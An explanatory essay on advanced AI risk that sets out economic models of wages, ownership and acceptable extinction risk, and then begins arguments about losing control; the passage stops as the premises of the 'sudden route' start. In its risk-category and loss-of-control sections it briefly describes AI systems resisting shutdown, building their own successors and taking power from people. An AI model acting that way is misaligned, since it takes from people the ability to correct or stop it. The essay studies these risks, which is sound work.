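# Economic and existential risks from advanced AI, and the case for governance, transparency and decentralised control

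## What the case claims

Advanced AI means AI that matches, exceeds or comes close to matching skilled people across most cognitive work. Many researchers, company heads and legislators argue that it could impoverish most workers, give a small group lasting power, or escape human control. They conclude that governments should regulate it, require its developers to disclose what they know, and prevent any one party from controlling it. Critics, including some who helped build the field, dispute every step of this argument.

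In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, joined the heads of AI laboratories in endorsing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who worked for Meta, publicly disagreed. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio took this disagreement as a sign of great uncertainty at the least. By 2026 OpenAI, one of the leading companies, was making much of the case itself. Its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI across the board) must be "democratically governed", and that disclosing risks and incidents is necessary but not sufficient. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same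 time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Such endorsements show that some people inside the industry share the worry. They are weaker evidence that rules would work, since an established firm can also gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes runs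 that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including computing capacity (known as "compute"), data and staff.

Post-training then makes the raw model useful. People rate its outputs, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the outputs they prefer. For mathematics and code, the developer can often replace the raters with a program that checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. This method works only when a machine can check the answer, which largely explains why AI is so much better at some kinds of work than at others.

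Running the finished model is called inference, and each copy needs far less compute to run than the model needed for training. Bengio (2024) estimated in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that the chips needed to train one human-level system could afterwards run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. An agent is a model combined with software that gives it tools, such as a memory and a web browser, so that it can plan and act over many steps towards a goal with little supervision.

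Weights matter to policy because they are expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Most leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and give customers access through an interface, so they can watch for abuse and cut off access. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model. Even when weights are closed, a developer can reproduce much of a model's ability at a fraction of the cost through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the stronger model's outputs.

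As of December 2026, AI agents independently complete a good deal of technical work that would take a skilled person several hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the testing group METR's estimates of the length of programming task that successive models could complete: about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours). METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that when models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) estimates that agents inside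 the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (the range is 1.3 to 3 times), probably mainly because AI is doing AI research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

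### Economic, catastrophic and existential risk

Economic risk, in this debate, is the chance that AI lowers most people's incomes or concentrates income and ownership in few hands. Economists often track it through the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Output can rise while the labour share falls, so most people may become poorer even as total income grows. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) uses "transformative AI" for technology that could bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* includes economists' studies of labour displacement, rising concentration of power and possible existential risks.

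Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, but nobody has settled how large the harm must be. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* includes both the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to human rights and democracy. A law that covered only deaths and financial losses would miss the damage to rights and democracy.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. It differs from catastrophic risk because the harm is permanent. Survivors could recover from a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population, so that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be existential, even though it might kill few people. Existential risks also don't have to develop out of catastrophic ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) allows for both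 a long period of catastrophic risks and severe existential risks that emerge suddenly, depending on how AI develops.

### Bengio's three categories

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, sorts the large dangers by who ends up with the power: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He describes how each would come about in his 2024 paper.

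The risk of chaos comes from access to capable AI. A small group that could never have recruited the necessary experts can use an AI system to gain the skills to make biological or chemical weapons, or to attack computer networks. The danger grows with the number of people who can use a capable model unmonitored.

Bengio argues that power could become concentrated because whoever controls the first AI system far more capable than people may be able to use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop everyone else from building one. Modern democracy has depended on no single person being able to easily defeat a majority who can communicate and organise, and such a system could end that. A passage of Anthropic's own text, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), lists among the worst outcomes a group of humans using AI to seize power illegitimately, "including Anthropic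 employees or Anthropic itself". According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio thinks the media and the public give these issues of power too little attention.

In the remaining category, no human holds the power. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. This might happen if a system resists being switched off because it could not then reach its goal. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, point out that AI systems could also gain influence without plotting for it, if people hand it over. Companies, governments and armies may cut back on human checking because it is slow and their rivals have stopped paying for it.

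Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Restricting advanced AI to a few trusted parties keeps it from terrorists but makes those parties more powerful. Bengio warns that racing to build it before an adversary does could greatly increase the threats to democracy and the danger of rogue AI.

Other schemes sort risks by cause. The safety report divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts lost jobs as a systemic risk. Bengio's three categories don't list lost wages separately, and cover them only to the extent that people who lose their income also lose power. The economic part of the case therefore needs its own support.

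### The premises

The case is a chain of six steps, set out below. The first five stay close to the argument of Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, but spell out the economic harm. The sixth draws more on Bengio's own proposals.

1. Companies will build advanced AI within years, or within a couple of decades.
2. Advanced AI could do very large harm by at least one of four routes: lower incomes for most workers, mass attacks by small groups, lasting unchecked power for a few, and loss of control.
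3. Nothing that developers now know how to do reliably prevents these harms, and making AI more capable will not by itself supply the missing methods.
4. Market incentives and rivalry between states will not close the gap.
5. Public rules can reduce the risk by more than they cost.
6. The rules that do this include transparency requirements, which are legal duties on developers to disclose safety plans, test results or incidents, and measures that keep any one party from holding unchecked control.

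Governments should therefore adopt such rules.

Premise 1 is partly about timing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares well-known forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI at work inside their own companies. He finds that real work is messier than the forecasts imply and that the tasks AI can manage are much shorter, though he still calls the capabilities impressive. If he is right, governments have more time, which weakens the case for emergency measures but not the rest of the argument.

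Premise 2 holds if any one of its four routes does, which makes it easier to defend than it looks. But this creates a problem later in the argument, because the routes require different rules. For example, good evidence of falling wages would not justify controls on biological information.

Premise 4 rests on ordinary economics. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can earn $2 billion by skipping three months of tests, and that skipping them adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than its total value, say $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, less than the $2 billion it gains by releasing early. Competition makes this worse, since a cautious company may only hand the $2 billion to a reckless one. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records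 Bengio's similar conclusion that AGI should not be left solely to market forces or geopolitical rivalry.

Companies do respond to some dangers, though. OpenAI reports that its documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after its response to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this case a company reacted to a harm it had already seen, so Premise 4 is strongest for harms that people would not survive the first time they happened.

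Premise 5 is more important than its place in the list suggests, because someone can accept the first four and still reject the conclusion if they think governments would write bad rules or use good ones to entrench themselves. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues respond that society already relies on public oversight of medicines, finance and nuclear energy. The comparison supports the idea that oversight can work, but it is less useful for a technology that, as they say, may progress explosively and behave adversarially.

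### Four forms of decentralised control

Decentralised control, the second half of premise 6, means dividing the power to build, run, alter or stop AI among several parties. People use the phrase for four different arrangements.

Under competing developers, several companies or states each build their own frontier models and keep full authority over them. Nobody has a monopoly, so a customer or government that distrusts one developer can turn to another. The drawback is the race described in premise 4.

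Open weights let anyone with suitable hardware run and alter a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues credit them with large benefits for research and for users with few resources. They also note that a developer cannot recall the weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. Once the weights are released, then, no one has the power to stop the model, and the power to build the next frontier model stays with those who own the compute.

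Separate data centres or computers can also train one model together over a network, which lets people without a giant data centre pool their hardware. Training across many sites spreads control only when the sites have independent owners who can refuse to take part. A company that trains across ten of its own data centres still makes every decision itself.

Divided authority leaves a single system or company in place but splits decisions about it among several parties. A release might need the agreement of a board, an outside auditor and a regulator, or any one of several governments might be able to halt a training run. Bengio proposes non-profit laboratories governed jointly by several countries, so that no individual, company or government could use the most powerful AI for its own ends.

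That proposal also shows how the forms can conflict. If five rival national projects merged into one laboratory run jointly by seven governments, each with a veto, authority over the leading system would be split seven ways, but the number of independent developers would fall from five to one. Bengio proposes a network of such laboratories in different countries, which would restore some independence but also some chance of a race.

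### Which evidence bears on which premise

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Tests of models, company records of agents' work, forecasts | Tests lean towards work that a machine can check |
| 2. Harm to incomes | Economic models; data on jobs, pay and output | The data describe earlier AI; the models depend on their assumptions |
| 2. Attacks, unchecked power, loss of control | Experiments, incidents, theoretical arguments, surveys of experts | Nobody can observe the worst outcomes in advance |
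| 3. No reliable prevention | Experiments on models and safeguards, incidents | Models may behave differently under test |
| 4. Weak incentives | Formal models of races, company conduct | Companies choose much of what outsiders see |
| 5 and 6. Rules, disclosure, spread control | The record of laws and institutions, in AI and elsewhere | AI laws are young, and older industries differ |

Company secrecy affects several rows. METR had deep access to Anthropic for its study of AI-driven research, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk from the published version. Readers can see the estimate of a doubled pace but cannot check the analysis of what might slow it down.

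The evidence is strongest for harms already under way, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and weakest for the outcomes that would matter most. Governments that act early may therefore entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". One way round it, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recommend, is to write strict requirements now that take effect only when AI reaches set levels of capability. Somebody must then be able to tell when AI has reached those levels, but METR's testers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

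## Economic models of wages, ownership and extinction risk

Existing data on jobs and pay describe AI that still depends on people, so economists have to use models to study how advanced AI would affect incomes. These models can show what would have to be true for most workers to lose out, and which remedies would then work, but not whether this will happen. Economists have used similar methods to work out how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

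### Work that either people or computers can do

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from a list of every type of work that produces something of value. People can do each type, and so can computers with enough compute. For any type of work ω, the total amount is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute it takes to reproduce one unit of human work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 5 units of compute to reproduce, then 100 hours from people and 50 units of compute supply 110 hours of bookkeeping between them.

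Restrepo (who sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic) assumes that AGI arrives and that the stock of compute grows without limit. He defines AGI's arrival as the point when α becomes finite for every type of work, so that enough compute could do any job. This includes physical work, because computers can control machines, and even work that seems to need a human touch. A therapist's warmth may be hard to copy, but he thinks a system that knew the patient perfectly and never tired could make up for its absence. That would take a lot of compute, and since compute is finite at any moment, it may still make sense to leave some work to people.

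The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work. If the amount of this work stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and national defence. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while output grows forever, and its price stays within bounds. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics. As compute grows, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people.

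This seems to conflict with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing would take time away from legal work. By the same logic, people should be able to specialise in the work where AI's advantage is smallest, and live well from it.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage still leaves people with useful work but doesn't make their pay keep up with the economy. Suppose that AI does all the research and people do all the farming, and that both are bottlenecks. The number of farmers is fixed, so the food supply stays the same while research keeps doubling. Before long, more research adds almost nothing and more food is worth a great deal, so the economy gains by moving some compute into farming. People and machines then do the same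 job, and the cost of the machines sets people's pay.

### Wages stay positive while their share vanishes

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output settles into the form

Y = A(Q + H)

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute produces, and Q is all the compute in the economy. H is the compute it would take to replace everyone, assuming each person does the task that is hardest for compute to reproduce. Human work and compute add together, and a worker earns A times the compute their work saves. If the compute needed to replace someone for an hour could otherwise produce $30 of output, that person earns $30 an hour. AGI therefore doesn't push wages to zero, because compute still has other uses.

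This limit also applies to pay for supplementary work. If actors, for example, earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, someone would automate acting. Firms leave such work to people only because enough people do it to keep pay below that cost.

The labour share is then at most H/(Q + H). Suppose it would take 10¹⁶ operations a second to replace each of 8 billion people, which is within the range Restrepo cites for the human brain. H is then 8 × 10²⁵. The labour share is at most about 44% if machines supply 10²⁶ operations a second, and at most about 0.008% if they supply 10³⁰. Each worker saves the same amount of compute in both cases, so each earns the same wage. But output is about 5,600 times larger with 10³⁰, and all of the increase goes to the owners of compute.

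Restrepo cites an estimate of about 10²¹ operations a second for the world's existing computers, so even 10²⁶ is a hundred thousand times more. The figure for the brain is also very uncertain. If replacing a person took 10¹⁸ operations a second, the fall in the labour share would be delayed until machines had a hundred times more compute, which is fewer than seven further doublings. The brain may also be a poor guide, since a program that keeps accounts might need far less compute than an accountant's brain. In that case, wages and the labour share would both be lower for any given stock of machines.

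How disruptive the transition is for workers depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile. Total wages rise steadily, although people in a given trade have periods of falling pay as they move out of automated tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large premiums, but these disappear as soon as AI can do the last of those tasks.

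Restrepo also models the case where compute does scientific research. Output then grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year. This is far faster than any large economy has grown for long, but output doesn't become infinite in finite time.

### Would workers be better off?

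Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. If a small group of workers left to set up a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce exactly what a group of their size earned in the old economy, because the model has constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). In a competitive market, their leaving cannot raise total output, so the wages they would give up must be at least as high as what they would produce in the zone.

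The proof applies to workers as a whole, so some workers can still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy were scarce too, people in the zone would have to compete with AI for them, and wages could fall. Restrepo replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but someone who owns no land could still be worse off.

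In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers will gain from full automation. Restrepo's proof compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation. Today's economy already has a good deal of automation, and it's unclear whether workers would gain from automating the rest. Thompson and his co-authors cite evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also question whether owners with overwhelming political power would keep paying workers what their work adds to output, as the model assumes.

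Their other objections concern the technology. They argue that rare earth minerals could limit growth however capable the machines are, and that no amount of compute can replace athletes, because spectators want to see people struggle. The second objection is weaker than it seems, since Thompson and colleagues show that output could grow without limit even if AI never learned to do everything. For example, athletes could remain human while sport shrank to a tiny share of the economy.

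They also doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper. Ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which AI relies on, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If they are right, Restrepo's end state could be so far off that the transition matters more.

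*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, January 2026) gives a more hopeful view of that transition. It starts from the identity that the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If output is $100 an hour and labour gets 60% of it, the wage is $60. If automation raises output to $130 and cuts the share to 50%, the wage rises to $65. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages.

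They estimate that the labour share is above that level in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. They also estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019.

The theorem shows that wages can rise as the labour share falls, but these estimates don't establish that they would. In the simplest version of the production function they use, a 1% rise in the labour share λ changes the wage by (1 − λ ln k)%, where k is capital per hour worked. Because of the logarithm, the result depends on the unit used to measure capital. With a labour share of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour, k is 250 and the formula gives −2.3%, so a lower share raises wages. If we count the same capital in thousands of dollars, k is 0.25 and the formula gives +1.8%, so a lower share reduces wages.

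Autor and Kausik also point out that if the labour share falls because firms use market power to keep more for themselves, wages fall too. They add that wages can fall under what Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo have called "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without making production much cheaper.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving in those tasks, and concludes that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. A gain that small gives workers very little protection against a fall in labour's share of income. If output per hour rose by 0.66%, a fall in that share from 60% to 59.6% would leave average hourly pay roughly unchanged.

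Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years and Restrepo's model describes the long run, so the two are compatible. The forecast is also dated, because it depends on the number of tasks that AI can do at a profit, and METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can handle have risen from minutes to hours since 2023. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, accept that AI's economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding have disappointed so far. They attribute this to slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise, and still expect a large change if AI becomes able to do all essential work.

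### Who would own the income

Growiec and his co-authors look at where the income goes when it no longer goes to workers. In their model, output comes from physical capital K, human thinking H and AI software:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Physical capital includes computers and robots as well as ordinary machines and buildings. Physical capital and the instructions it carries out are of little use without each other.

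The results depend on how well AI can replace human thinking. As long as AI is only a tool, human thought remains the scarce input and workers keep their share of income. If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, people move into the remaining ones, where they are scarce and well paid. Inequality rises for a while, then gradually returns towards its old level. But if AI can do every essential task, the share of income going to human work falls towards zero. So does the share going to AI software, because software is easy to copy. Physical capital becomes the scarce input, and its share of income approaches 100%.

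An economy could therefore look normal even after automating 99% of essential tasks, and stop looking normal only once it automated the last 1%. Restrepo's model has the same threshold, so two of the gloomiest predictions about the labour share depend on the assumption that AI will eventually do all the essential tasks. Evidence that AI now does many tasks well can't settle whether it will.

Growiec and colleagues expect AI ownership to be distributed far more unequally than skill. People differ in talent and schooling, but each person has only one brain. Capital is less equally distributed because people can accumulate it without limit and leave it to their children. AI is even more concentrated, because very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and a company that has one can copy it onto as many chips as it can get.

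They support this with US Gini coefficients, which range from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Once nearly all income comes from capital, income is distributed much as capital is, and most people own very little capital.

### Basic income, basic capital and taxes

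Restrepo suggests responding with a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing out the income from it. Growiec and colleagues compare a wider set of responses.

A universal basic income gives everyone the same regular payment. In the model, the payment alone doesn't change inequality, partly because the model measures inequality by variance. Adding the same sum to every income leaves the variance unchanged, even though the sum matters a lot to someone with no other income. The effect does depend largely on who pays, though. The payment must also grow with the income from capital, or it will become insignificant as the economy expands.

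If all income came from capital, and the government taxed it at 50% and shared the revenue equally, the income gap between any two people would halve. Someone who owned no capital would receive half the average income, and someone whose income was 100 times the average before tax would end up with 50.5 times the average.

Universal basic capital gives everyone an equal holding of capital. One proposal would require large firms to give part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal shares to everyone. The payments grow with the capital stock, so legislatures don't have to keep raising them. People must be barred from selling their holdings, or many would sell and ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues favour this approach because it changes who owns the capital. Under a tax, the capital stays with a small group, who have a strong incentive to hide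 it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments.

The table below sets out the main features of their comparison. It assumes that governments pay out the revenue from taxes and permits equally.

| Remedy | Long-run effect if some essential work still needs people | Long-run effect after full automation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic capital | Ownership and incomes more equal | Ownership and incomes more equal | Owners may move capital abroad |
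| Tax on capital, compute or robots | Incomes more equal, ownership unchanged | Incomes more equal, ownership unchanged | Evasion, and lobbying to keep payments low |
| Auctioned permits to build compute or robots | Incomes more equal, ownership unchanged | Incomes more equal, ownership unchanged | Governments must monitor construction closely |
| Tax on land or energy | Weaker effect on incomes | Weaker effect on incomes | Natural resources earn under 5% of income |
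| Tax on consumption | Weaker effect on incomes | Weaker effect on incomes | Misses output that AI uses for its own expansion |
| Tax on AI software or its use | None, after some early help | None | The share of income going to software shrinks |

The last row bears on a current dispute over whether to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which AI companies use to measure use. Several Americans have proposed such taxes. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, lists proposals by the investor Mark Cuban for a federal charge per token, by Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo for a 10% surcharge, and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a 3% levy on revenue. Critics object that companies decide for themselves how to divide text into tokens and so could reduce the count. They also say that the price of a token has been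 falling so fast that any fixed charge would soon be either prohibitive or trivial, and that taxing domestic providers would favour foreign ones.

Wossnig simulates an economy in which AI and robots gradually take over work. In a country that owns its AI, a wealth tax cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income hardly changes it. If a country imports its AI, the lasting profit goes to a foreign owner as a licence fee, and ownership of about 70% of the country's capital eventually moves abroad. The country can't capture that profit by taxing residents' wealth, only by taxing sales within the country or the fee as it crosses the border.

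Wossnig and Growiec's group disagree about whether owning AI software will stay profitable. In the model of Growiec and his co-authors, each input is paid roughly what it contributes, and software earns less and less as it becomes abundant. Wossnig assumes that the owners of AI can keep charging about an eighth of total output, and suggests that this share could double as they gain market power. Both results depend on what the economists assume about competition, so neither is a forecast. If a handful of companies keep control of the best models, taxes on AI profits matter more than the table suggests. The best policy for countries without a leading AI company may be quite different from the American one.

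### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) adds the possibility of human extinction, whereas the models so far assume that people survive. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, reports that Jones has in mind both an AI-designed virus in the wrong hands and loss of control over AI.

Suppose that running advanced AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but brings a chance δ of extinction each year. After T years, people survive with probability e^(−δT) and consume c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is what they consume today. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

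EU = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

where u is the utility, or wellbeing, that consumption brings. N and ρ affect the costs and the benefits equally, so they drop out of the decision. It is worth running the AI for as long as

δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. A 1% risk of extinction then costs as much as losing 6% of consumption. If AI brings 10% growth, the gamble is worth taking. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and people should switch the AI off at once.

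Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so at some point they should stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility follows the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling brings the same gain. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, people should then run the AI for 40 years, which raises their consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% risk.

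The difference arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is 2. Utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It is 6 today, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

Jones's fuller model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start, and lets AI lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

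| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, longer lives matter much more than limitless wealth. Raising utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction if people would otherwise get no richer. But they would get richer even without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1% in Jones's example. The gain from longer lives has no such ceiling. With a discount rate of 1% and a death rate of 1%, the future loses 2% of its value each year. Halving the death rate cuts this to 1.5%, which makes the same standard of living worth a third more in total. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk.

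Jones's inputs are illustrative, and he describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as completely made up. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. If research can make AI safer, it may be best to wait until it has, rather than choose between now and never.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar comparison and get much starker answers. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without transformative AI and 30% with it, and discount the future at 3%. Writing W₀ for total welfare without AI and W₁ for welfare if AI goes well, the largest immediate risk of extinction worth taking is

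p = 1 − W₀/W₁

This is about 45% when γ is 1, but it falls to about 1 in 100,000 when γ is 2, a level that would rule out almost any real project.

Both calculations use the same curvature (γ = 2), and nearly all of the gap between this figure and Jones's 4.9% comes from the value each places on being alive. Growiec and Prettner treat life as no better than death when a person consumes one unit, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 units. When γ is 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. People at that level of consumption are already so close to the ceiling on utility that more wealth would add almost nothing. Putting Jones's value of 6 into Growiec and Prettner's formula, with their growth and discount rates unchanged, raises the acceptable risk to about 8%. Their figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore deserves little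 weight, but a limit of a few percent is consistent with both models if lives don't get longer.

They acknowledge that AI could save lives, but reply that it could also create new ways for humanity to die out, and that the risk from AI is far greater than the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes that it might remove. This doesn't fully answer Jones, because the gain in his model comes from preventing ordinary deaths from causes like cancer and heart disease.

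All of these calculations also assume that the typical person receives the average gain, which the models of wages give strong reasons to doubt. By Jones's first rule, a 1% yearly risk is worth taking only for someone whose consumption grows by more than 6% a year because of it. An owner of compute might well gain that much, but a worker whose wage had stopped rising would not, and both would face the same chance of being killed. Sharing out the income from AI would therefore change how much risk most people had reason to accept.

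### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes it as given that companies will build advanced AI and calculates how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. It begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it infected. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

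If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption (about 180), and η is the effectiveness of the spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values, a δ of 1% and an η of 0.01, so raising spending by 1% would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9999%. The product of δ, V and η is 0.018, so even these values would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP.

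Jones's full model gives larger figures. It assumes that the danger comes after ten years, that at most half of a 1% risk is removable, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, the average best share is still above 8%. These figures leave out the welfare of future generations, so even people who cared only about their own lives would have reason to pay.

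Growiec and Prettner find a far higher number. When γ is 1, they conclude that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In their model, AI makes consumption grow by 30% a year, so even after this sacrifice people would be back at their starting level in about seven years. The figure measures only what complete safety would be worth. Jones's calculation is more useful to a government because it also includes how much spending can reduce the risk.

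Jones had to assume a value for how effectively spending reduces the risk, and his result depends heavily on it. In a simplified version of his formula, the best share of GDP to spend is roughly 60% for each percentage point of risk, minus 20% to allow for how hard the risk is to reduce. If the risk is below about a third of 1%, the best share is zero. If spending a year's GDP removed a quarter of the removable risk instead of half, the deduction would double to 40%, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about two thirds of 1%.

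## Arguments that people could lose control

The models of how much to spend on safety take the chance of extinction as given and don't cover how people would lose control of AI. One argument is that a capable system with goals nobody intended could gain power too quickly for people to stop it. Another is that people could gradually hand over so much of the work of running society to AI that they can no longer influence society, even if no system rebels.

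The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks, which roughly match these routes. A decisive risk involves an overt takeover, for example by an uncontrollable superintelligence (a system far more capable than people). An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and damage to political and economic institutions, until society can't recover. Both kinds of catastrophe end in permanent loss, but they come about differently. People might get only one chance to prevent a decisive catastrophe, whereas they would get many chances to prevent an accumulative one but might see each step as too small to be worth resisting.

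"Loss of control" has competing definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found that the definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for people regaining control, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a loss with no clear way to regain it. They separate three degrees: deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained; and strict loss of control, which is permanent, such as extinction. They left out gradual disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

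### The sudden route

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods and are better than people at the skills that bring power.
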